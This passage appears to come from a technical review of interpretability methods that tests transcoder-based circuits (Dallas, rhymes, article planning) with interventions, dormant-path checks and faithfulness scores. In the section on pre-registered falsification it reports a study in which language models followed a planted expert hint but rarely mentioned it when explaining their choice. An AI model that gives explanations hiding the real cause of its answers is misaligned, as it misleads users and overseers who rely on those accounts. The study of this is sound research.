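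They then ran 60 prompts through existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and added up how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next token. With ordinary transcoders, the total rose fairly steadily from the first layer to the last. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

Their most detailed case is a sentence from the MIT licence, which accompanies a lot of free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". The ordinary transcoders gave a graph in which features for words about selling combined with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph ran mostly from features for individual tokens, as though the model had memorised the text, and the researchers found no counterpart in it to the verb-list features. Yet when they pushed those features in the opposite direction in Gemma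 itself, the prediction changed from "sell" to "selling", and the same happened with a licence they had made up.

This evidence is consistent with the idea that cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but the researchers acknowledge that it isn't proof. Nobody has a ground-truth circuit for either model. Gemma may recall the licence from something like a table, in which case the intermediate structure is an artifact of the ordinary transcoders. Showing that the verb-list features can change the answer does not show that they normally produce it.

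The cross-layer transcoder is also partly designed to shift features towards early layers, since it merges repeated features into one early feature. In one pair of graphs that Ameisen and colleagues compare, the average path from prompt to output has 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. The path may be shorter only because repetition was removed. But in their Copenhagen example, the cross-layer graph also omits an interaction that the ordinary graph shows, in which "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature and the two kinds then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues say the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if this interaction also occurs in the network.

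The explanation in terms of the loss is also less certain than the toy case suggests. The researchers suggested, but had not tried, penalising a feature's decoder vectors separately for each layer, which would remove the advantage the loss gives to features that write to many layers. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba, reported little change in how activity was spread over the layers.

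The Dallas graph also comes from a cross-layer transcoder, and a transcoder with this bias toward skipping steps would be more likely to omit a real Texas step than to add a false one. The direct shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin" are more doubtful, because the transcoder might have produced them by merging steps that the network takes separately.

### Transcoder features and the network's own neurons

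A transcoder can match a layer using parts of its own. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a layer's actual neurons, using what they call sparsified MLPs. These keep the original layer but let only its most active neurons through, typically about 50 for each token. A layer in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured two kinds of error. Reconstruction error is the difference between the layer's true output and the imitation. Replacement error is the change in the whole model's next-token probabilities when the imitation replaces the layer. Without further training, the sparsified layers did badly on both. After they added a small trained correction to the output, the sparsified layers had a lower replacement error than transcoders, but still a higher reconstruction error. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction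 without mattering to the model's behaviour.

The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly on the model's next-token probabilities, whereas transcoders are usually trained only on layer outputs. Even so, one family of transcoders, Google's Gemma Scope, gave attribution graphs that traced more of the output to features and less to error nodes.

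Their Jacobian results are harder to explain away. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's was about 0.3. The neuron features, each of which closely matches a single original neuron, scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Sparsity alone does not account for the low overall figure, because an equal number of original neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers.

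About two-thirds of the way through the same model, neuron features made up 9% of one transcoder's features but 64% of its activations. They are much less common in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran a simpler experiment. They took one layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a fresh layer of the same design to reproduce its outputs. The shared design should have made this the ideal case for recovering the original neurons by matching outputs. The fresh layer recovered 73% of them. With half as many neurons it recovered 28%, with a quarter as many 6%, and with an eighth as many less than 1%. Even the smallest version accounted for about 85% of the variation in the original's output, so it imitated the layer fairly well while recovering almost none of its neurons.

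The results for cross-layer transcoders are only preliminary and come from two open ones, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This could be because the ability to write across layers draws features away from the network's own parts. It could also be because the network really does build up some features over several layers, since no single neuron would match those.

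A feature can be real without matching a single neuron, because a network can use a direction that it spreads over several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons that also respond to other things become active in one layer, and the transcoder combines neurons of this kind into cleaner features for "red". Transcoder features are also much better than single neurons at picking out particular two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 common phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best-matching feature and looked at the text that activated it most. The text contained the phrase 76% of the time for transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B and almost never for single neurons. They are unsure how far the original model represents such things separately.

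Transcoders partially recover the true features when researchers know those features in advance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test on a transformer built for this purpose. The vectors that the transcoder's features wrote to the output had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The average for a sparse autoencoder was 0.47.

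We need separate evidence before treating a transcoder feature as part of the network. A close match to a neuron, in both what the feature responds to and what it writes, is fairly good evidence. A sensible label and a low reconstruction error are not enough, because a feature can have both without corresponding to anything the network uses.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) study the network's own weights instead of building a replacement model. They divide the weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals, and train a second network to estimate which pieces matter on a given input. Pieces can add up to the original weights and still be the wrong division, so they also require that any combination of the unimportant pieces can be removed without changing the output. Testing only the removal of all those pieces at once would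 be too easy, because two pieces that push the output in opposite directions may cancel. Removing both would then change nothing, even though the network uses each of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. To check the condition, they searched for the most damaging combination of removals and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, on a scale where zero means no change. The change was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Their decomposition therefore meets the condition only against a fairly short search, though they do not think a good decomposition has to withstand every such attack.

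## Testing a circuit's predictions by intervening on the original network

Because a transcoder can match a network's outputs and still take different steps, researchers test a candidate circuit on the original network. They use the circuit to predict how changing one internal state would affect the output, make that change in the original network, and check whether the output changes as predicted. This is the strongest of the common tests because the result comes from the network they want to explain. How strongly a success supports the circuit depends on how they make the change and on what other circuits would have predicted.

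### Changing a feature in a network that does not contain it

Claude 3.5 Haiku has no transcoder features to switch off, so researchers alter what such a feature would have contributed. They calculate its activation $a$ on the prompt and choose a multiplier $M$. Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature, −1 reverses it, and 5 makes it five times as strong. They then add

$$\Delta y = (M - 1)\, a\, W_{dec}$$

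to the network's own MLP output, where $W_{dec}$ is the feature's decoder vector. To insert a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they choose an activation for it and add that multiple of its decoder vector.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers. Adding its vectors at each layer as the network runs could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 already alters what layer 3 computes. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers once, at the start, and holding them fixed, so only the layers after that range can change in response. They also keep the attention patterns as they were on the unaltered prompt.

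Part of the test then passes almost automatically. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the score of a token. Suppressing A is almost bound to lower B, because A's direct effect on B depends on the same vectors and frozen attention used to compute the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this result "for free". The effects on C and the token are a real test, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the network's output as the most important evidence.

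### The Dallas experiment

Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed the groups of features in the Dallas graph one at a time, having settled the labels and groupings before they measured any effects. The results all fit the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

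They then tried to change the state from Texas to California. To find California features, they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and got a matching graph, in which "Oakland" leads to "California" and then to "say Sacramento". They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" features. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". Similar swaps worked for other places, but features for places that were not US states had to be activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

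The interventions were strong. To suppress a group, Lindsey and colleagues set its features to a negative multiple of their original values. In another experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they made the model give synonyms instead of opposites by inserting "synonym" features at six times their normal activation. The change began to work at about four times. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero often fails to change the answer, and that inserted features often need activations well above their usual level. They suspect that they have to overcompensate because their features capture only part of the mechanism, and they call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc.

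Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model actually reasons in two steps here, alongside the direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Their interventions do not measure how much each route contributes. Suppressing "Dallas" weakens both routes. Driving "Texas" below zero removes its support for "Austin" and also pushes against that answer, which may overcome a shortcut that would have been enough alone. The swap therefore shows that the state features can determine the answer, but the shortcut may still provide much of the support for "Austin" on the unaltered prompt. Setting "Texas" to exactly zero and recording how far the score of "Austin" falls would give a better estimate of how much "Texas" contributes.

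Readers can try part of this themselves. *The Residual Stream*, a newsletter from the public interpretability platform Neuronpedia, demonstrates a tool for suppressing steps of the Dallas circuit on an attribution graph.

### How often the predictions come true

Ameisen and colleagues also checked their graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. They then compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

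The agreement is good, but partly because direct effects are almost bound to match. The comparison also ignores direction, so a pair could count as a match even if removing a feature strengthened a later one when the graph predicted that the removal would weaken it.

The graphs predict the size of an effect less well. One layer after a disturbance, the error in the local replacement model's response was about 0.4, where predicting no change would score 1. Over more layers, the direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size became badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model freezes the divisors that keep the original network's activations at a workable scale.

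In their addition example, one prediction was right and another was slightly off. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers "36+59" with 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as though it had added the 9 to another 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Someone who saw only the first result might have thought the circuit more exact than it is.

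### The features still come from the transcoder

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld regard the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation of this kind. The intervention makes Claude 3.5 Haiku itself answer "Sacramento", and if the transcoder misrepresented the model's computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. But researchers still manipulate the transcoder's features, so the experiment only reduces their dependence on the replacement model.

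"Inserting California" means adding vectors to the network's activations. The label "California" has no effect on the later layers, which respond only to the numbers. Part of a vector might match a general representation of California that the network uses for many purposes, while another part might directly make the network more likely to output "Sacramento". The transcoder could combine the two in one feature, and the experiment would still succeed. Researchers can avoid this problem by intervening on the network's own neurons, although a neuron may do several unrelated things.

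Another check is to run the method on a network whose mechanism researchers have already worked out. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports such a check. The mechanism comes from a 2023 study by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible ending is a number above 11. They found MLP neurons that together lower the scores of earlier years and raise the scores of later ones, with a cutoff that depends on the starting year.

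Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. The replacement model built from it predicted the same next token as the original 59% of the time. The researchers built an attribution graph for the 1711 sentence and picked out the features with the most influence on the ten most likely answers. They then replaced 11 with each of the other possible starting years and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every possible ending year.

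The features only partly matched the known mechanism. Many promoted larger numbers, but the one with the greatest influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature had an effect only when the starting year was 11. A third, which ranked 14th of 137 for influence on one of the answers, promoted small numbers and suppressed large ones, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire's researchers compare the narrowest features to lookups for special cases, which resemble the tables that cross-layer transcoders learned in the Boolean experiment.

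Some of the mismatch may come from Goodfire's procedure. Goodfire chose features using one prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined results from many. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the output but not its interactions with other features. Because Goodfire ran no interventions, we can't tell from the comparison whether GPT-2 uses the extra features. The comparison does show that a transcoder can find features relevant to a known mechanism and still divide the computation differently from the network's neurons.

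### Why a success counts only against some rivals

Šekrst and Geld write that if the Dallas explanation had been wrong, the intervention would have refuted it. But the intervention can refute a wrong explanation only if that explanation predicts something other than "Sacramento". A successful prediction gives an explanation little support over a rival that predicts the same result and fits what researchers already know about the network.

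Some invented numbers show how much this matters. A researcher gives the state-first circuit a probability of 0.2 before the experiment, and the rest goes to one rival. If the circuit is right, the swap has a 0.9 chance of producing "Sacramento". The interventions are imperfect, so this chance is less than 1. If the rival would produce "Sacramento" with a chance of 0.6, then after a success the probability of the circuit is

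$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 0.27$$

If the rival would produce it with a chance of only 0.1, the same success gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

The experiment and its result are identical in the two cases. Only the rival is different.

The Dallas circuit has both sorts of rival explanation. One is that the model memorised the ending of the whole sentence and doesn't use its representation of Texas to answer. Replacing Texas with California should then have very little effect, so the answer "Sacramento" is strong evidence against memorisation. Another is that the "Texas" features directly make the word "Austin" more likely, and the "California" features do the same for "Sacramento", whatever the question asks. If that were true, the swap would be almost as likely to succeed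 as it would be if the proposed circuit were correct.

One suppression result seems to count against the word-push account. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model stopped naming capitals, although on that account "Texas" should have kept promoting "Austin". But they set those features below zero, which could have lowered the score of every capital directly and outweighed the support from "Texas".

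A cleaner test is to change the prompt to ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas (Houston). With "California" in place of "Texas", the state-first circuit predicts "Los Angeles", while word-push still predicts "Sacramento". Suppose the probability of "Los Angeles" is 0.8 under the state-first circuit and 0.05 under word-push. A researcher who gave the state-first circuit a probability of only 0.27 after the first experiment would raise it to 0.86 after seeing "Los Angeles".

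Repeating the original swap with Georgia, Ohio and Oregon would be much less useful. If word-push explains "Sacramento", it probably explains "Atlanta" too, so new successes would do little to help us decide between the two accounts.

### Planned rhymes

In the rhyme case, the main rival explanations make different predictions. If Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme at the end of the first line, changing the plan there should change the last word of the second line. If it improvises, a change at that point should affect that word much less.

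Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added "green", a feature they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token at a time, and it affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. In another test, suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Instead of "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit, the model produced a transition that suited "habit".

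The researchers next inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model write the whole second line. The line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases, and the model usually changed the rest of the line to fit. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

Inserting "rabbit" had no effect at neighbouring tokens, which suggests that it does more than make rabbits the topic. A change of topic could explain the endings without a plan, but we would expect it to have some effect at those tokens too. It is less clear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without planning.

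### Planning an article

In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen defined planning using two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that the word fits. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may later cause it to write "Austin". But the model would write "is" first even if it didn't represent "Austin", so the representation is unlikely to meet the backward condition.

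They do not treat the ability to read a future word from a model's activations as evidence of planning. A model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass that test by counting in twos, which requires no plan.

The main experiment used five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to select "accountant" before it can choose between "a" and "an". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct, doing so more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always chose "a".

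Hanna and Ameisen looked for features at the end of the prompt that represented the planned word. They included a feature if it raised the score of that word or its beginning, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that most activated the feature. They set these features to zero where a model had answered correctly and raised them to five times their normal activation where it had failed. Zeroing made "an" less likely, and boosting made it much more likely. Neither had much effect where "a" was correct, which makes sense if the model uses "a" by default and needs a plan only to choose "an".

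They also ran the experiment on randomly chosen features active at the same position. Zeroing these sometimes did harm too, but boosting them did not help. The improvement from boosting the original features is therefore better evidence for planning than the damage from zeroing them.

An "accountant" feature might instead raise the score of "an" directly, because of the direction it happens to point in. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but froze all the others, leaving only the direct effect. Zeroing the planning features now harmed the answer less, and boosting them made it worse as often as better. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, as it does in their circuit, where "accountant" activates features for saying "an".

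The model may also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with a different task. The model reads that there were five dogs and four of them went away, and it has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". The features for the planned word again helped to choose the verb, and the model is much less likely to treat "is 1" as a single word.

The result for rhymes was mostly negative. The models completed 985 opening lines, and the larger ones produced a rhyme for more than half. The models often represented the rhyme word early, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line around it. So not every model that can write a couplet does the planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

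### When another component compensates

An intervention can fail to produce the predicted effect even when the circuit is right, because the rest of the network can compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was knocked out during factual recall, another layer increased its effect and partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same behaviour in attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Using a million tokens of ordinary training text, it found that many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, a small open model, had backups of this kind. The repair was imperfect and varied from input to input.

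Suppose an attention head contributes 2 to the score of "Austin", but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5 because later parts of the network make up the other 1.5. A researcher who looked only at the final score would underestimate the head's contribution by a factor of four. If later parts made up the full 2, the head would seem to contribute nothing.

It is also unclear which component to call the cause in such a case, because the head produced the effect in the intact network, while the backup produces it only after the damage. A how-actually explanation of the original behaviour concerns the head's contribution in the intact network. Researchers can measure that contribution by holding the later parts of the network at their original values during the intervention, although this also blocks any legitimate effects that pass through them.

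### When an intervention opens a dormant path

An intervention can also make a false circuit look right, which is the more serious error. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing part of an activation can produce the expected answer through a path the network doesn't normally use.

Here is a small invented case. An internal state has two coordinates. The first tracks the subject of the prompt, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is zero on every real prompt. On prompt A the state is $(1, 0)$, and on prompt B it is $(-1, 0)$. A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction carries the subject, and copies only the part of A's state along that diagonal into B. The state on B becomes

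$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the answer changes. Copying the whole state from A instead gives $(1, 0)$, which leaves the second coordinate at zero and the answer unchanged. The first result alone makes it look as though the diagonal direction carries the subject and the network uses it.

It therefore helps to compare the effect of changing one direction with the effect of changing the whole state, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) does using figures from Makelov and colleagues. In their task, a model has to pick which of two people receives something. Changing the misleading direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas replacing the MLP's whole activation increased it by 8%. But changing a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than changing the whole state, so a mismatch is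 only a warning sign. Wu and colleagues have replied that effects of this type can still be meaningful.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant paths in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B so that they could tell when an intervention used one of them. The added units stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After each of about 1.4 million interventions, they switched off the planted path to check whether the result depended on it.

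Distributed alignment search, one of the techniques they tested, trains a direction so that changing the network's state along it produces the desired answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of its successes came mainly through planted paths, as long as those paths pushed some unit outside its normal range. The search rewards any direction that works, so it tends to find such paths. Transcoder training has no such reward, which is a point in favour of the Dallas experiment, though researchers can introduce a similar bias when they choose the layer and strength of the intervention.

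On the he-or-she task, standard measures of how far an altered state is from natural states did worse than chance at identifying the false successes. Liu and Chen got better results by forcing units later in the network back into the range they have on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when single units had left their normal range, but less reliably when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

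In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. For Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one experiment on matching verbs to subjects. That experiment's search excluded, by design, the directions most likely to carry the real signal, so this rate is not typical. The check can miss unusual combinations, so the low figures do not rule out dormant paths in the other models.

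### When the push is too strong

Strong interventions are more likely to activate dormant paths, because they take a network further from the states it reaches on real prompts. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features' activations by as much as 15. The Dallas experiment also set "Texas" to a negative multiple of its normal level, which no prompt could have produced because a transcoder feature's activation can never fall below zero.

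Even a moderate change can take a state out of its natural range. Suppose natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, so that $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues found such departures with several common intervention methods. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden paths or causes changes in behaviour that the researcher doesn't notice. Whether a departure is harmless can depend on the claim being tested, because one that doesn't change the output may still undermine a claim about what happens between the intervention and the output.

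Choosing the strength after seeing the results adds a statistical problem. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers boosted a circuit they thought did the reasoning and suppressed one they thought did the copying. To find the values that worked best, they tried multipliers from 1 to 30 for the first and from −30 to −1 for the second. With the right values, the model consistently corrected its mistakes.

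Such a search makes success more likely even if the circuit is wrong. If a false account had a 5% chance of success at each of 30 strengths, and the trials were independent, it would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring strengths give similar results. Still, each extra attempt moves the experiment from the case where a success raised the probability to 0.69 towards the case where it raised it only to 0.27.

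### From relevance to organisation

An experiment can avoid all these errors and still support less than the proposed circuit implies. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role and from the organisation of the whole, and they add some principles for judging how much a result supports. They say researchers should treat their choice of measurement as part of the evidence, and their choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis to revise if necessary. Researchers should also look for what stays the same across conditions.

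The Dallas experiment gives good evidence that the "Texas" features are causally relevant, since changing them changed the answer. It also gives evidence about their causal role, because the answer changed to the capital of the inserted state, which is much more specific than a change to some other word. The groups that stayed the same matter too, because if suppressing "Dallas" had weakened everything in the graph, the result could have been due to general damage.

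There is less evidence about organisation. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on the part of the mouse brain that prepares a movement during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced this region in one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced it in both, its activity did not recover before the delay ended. So either side could maintain the preparation and restore the other, which silencing one side at a time would not have revealed.

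A comparable experiment on the Dallas prompt would suppress the state step alone, the shortcut alone, and then both, to test whether each route compensates when the other is suppressed or whether their effects add.

### Saying beforehand what would refute the circuit

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes that researchers decide what would count as failure before they see the test results. The paper studies whether language models draw on the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence made that option 64 to 68 percentage points more common. The models rarely mentioned the expert when they explained their choice.

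To find out whether the explanation still used the hint internally, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction to predict which option the expert had named. In one model, the direction predicted this very accurately, and intervening on it had a clear effect, larger than that of intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. As a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure. Intervening on this direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had named, and comparison with the random direction alone would not have shown this.

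Under the proposed standard, every positive result needs a control intervention that is as similar as possible to the main one but lacks the information in question. Researchers also check that the two interventions changed the network by similar amounts. They choose where to intervene before they know which locations produce an effect, they do not keep increasing the strength until an effect appears, and they analyse the final test data only once.

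The Dallas experiment meets part of this standard. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings in advance, but Ameisen and colleagues say they usually try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. In a stricter version, researchers would choose the layers and the strength on one set of cities and then test the circuit on another. As a control, they could insert equally influential features from the Oakland prompt that have nothing to do with California. They could also state in advance that the circuit fails if the model answers "Sacramento" when the question asks for the largest city.

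Eftekharizadeh counts a success only if it beats its control, and even then it may have another explanation. When an intervention fails, the claim is only "not established" by that intervention, at that place and strength, because the network might use the information in some other way. If the model kept answering "Houston" to the largest-city question, for example, the intervention might have been too weak, or another component might have compensated. Answering "Sacramento" would be more damaging to the claim, since word-push predicts exactly that answer.

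## When several circuits pass the same tests

The largest-city question could distinguish state-first from word-push, but researchers often have several candidate circuits that do equally well on every test so far. This happens easily with a very common test, in which they run a circuit without the rest of the network and score how closely its output matches the full network's.

### How a faithfulness score is computed

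The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" should end with "Mary". Picking the right name in such sentences is called indirect object identification (IOI), and it is the usual test for new methods of finding circuits. Suppose someone proposes that about a thousand of the connections in GPT-2 small perform this task. To test the proposal, they keep the normal signals on those connections and replace the signals on all the others. The replacements can be signals recorded on another prompt (the donor), averages over many prompts, or zeros.

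A donor usually resembles the original prompt but lacks the information that the task needs. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), give the example of a sentence about a war that lasted from 1973 to 19-something. Replacing 1973 with 1901 produces a donor that keeps the meaning of the sentence but no longer requires an ending above 73.

The faithfulness score then compares the circuit's output with the network's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, use

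$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in V}\left[D_{KL}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the circuit, $a$ is the type of replacement, and $V$ is a set of test prompts. $p_M$ and $p_{S,a}$ are the probabilities that the network and the circuit give to each possible answer. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of $p_M \log (p_M / p_{S,a})$ over the answers. It is zero when the probabilities agree and grows as they differ more, so the best possible score is zero. For example, suppose the network gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%. A circuit that gives them 60% and 40% scores about −0.09 on this prompt, and one that gives them 50% each scores about −0.19.

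The score also depends on what the researcher counts as part of the circuit. Some researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them, while others keep only the connections that the circuit includes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the first practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

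In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed three stricter tests. On a random example, the circuit and the full network should be equally likely to outperform each other. Once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the full network's. The circuit should also contain no superfluous connections. Two circuits that researchers had written into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, one passed two tests, another passed one, and the circuits for IOI and for comparing years passed none, although all four were far from random selections. Even if a circuit passes all three tests, other circuits may pass them too.

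### When the worse circuit has the higher score

Geng and colleagues asked whether the faithfulness score at least identifies the better of two circuits. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger one would have an advantage. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts, then measured how often its answers matched the intact network's on 100 new prompts. On the year task, they instead measured how often the circuit named a later year. They called a pair misranked if the circuit that did worse on the new prompts had the higher score.

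In their first experiment, they swapped some parts of circuits from earlier work for others, so that the results could not be due to a search method. With donor signals, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits across four language-model tasks. With zeros instead, the rate on the year task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in the misranked pairs the circuit with the higher score did worse by an average of 26 percentage points.

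They then compared circuits that four automatic search methods had produced for the same four tasks. With donor signals, the score misranked 13.2% of pairs for the best of these methods and 24.4% for the worst. Most of these mistakes were small, with the higher-scoring circuit doing worse by only one or two percentage points on average. Some disagreement is also expected because the score is based on probabilities, while the comparison counts matching answers. If two names are almost equally likely, a tiny change in probability can reverse the answer, while in other cases a much larger change may not affect it.

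Geng and colleagues attribute much of the misranking to the replacement signals. Parts inside the circuit receive these signals as input, so they run under conditions that never occur in the intact network. A circuit that happens to work well under those conditions can outscore one that reproduces the network's behaviour better. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that had been misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the network's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

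They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which makes a chance reversal more likely, but they counted a restoration only if it also worked on prompts not used in the search. Running the same search on pairs that the score had ranked correctly would be a useful control. If those pairs reversed just as easily, the restorations would show mainly that close rankings are fragile.

Geng and colleagues judge which circuit is better by its behaviour, as they acknowledge, and a circuit can match the network's answers without being its mechanism. They also used ten small networks that other researchers had trained to contain a known mechanism. On all ten, the circuits found by one search method, EAP-IG, agreed with the network on average at least as often as the known mechanism did. Agreement alone therefore gave no reason to choose the known mechanism over those circuits.

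### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, worked with networks so small that they could check almost every candidate. Their main example is a network that computes XOR from two inputs, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

They tried both of the usual ways to look for an explanation. The first is to find a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it does. The second is to start with an algorithm, look for neurons whose states correspond to its intermediate steps, and check the match by copying states between runs, as in the example of the network that adds three numbers.

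Méloux and colleagues first searched a network for circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also tried the reverse order, starting with candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. They tested only two algorithms, but both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

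One neuron can have two readings. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2. Either reading can be part of a consistent account as long as other neurons supply the distinction it leaves out.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of circuit readings was 38, and with five it was 910,000. The corresponding medians for the algorithm-first search were 8 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. These counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits and never treated a group of neurons as a single gate.

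In another respect, the totals exaggerate the conflict. The search allowed superfluous connections, so adding one idle connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit. Méloux and colleagues also call two explanations incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network could run the algorithm in both places at once, and then both explanations would be true.

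### Whether the result extends to large networks

There are reasons to expect fewer explanations to survive testing in a language model. XOR has only four inputs, so a false explanation has few chances to fail, while researchers can test a circuit for IOI on thousands of sentences. Méloux and colleagues also found that training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model learns far more tasks than that. But it also has far more parts that could make up alternative circuits.

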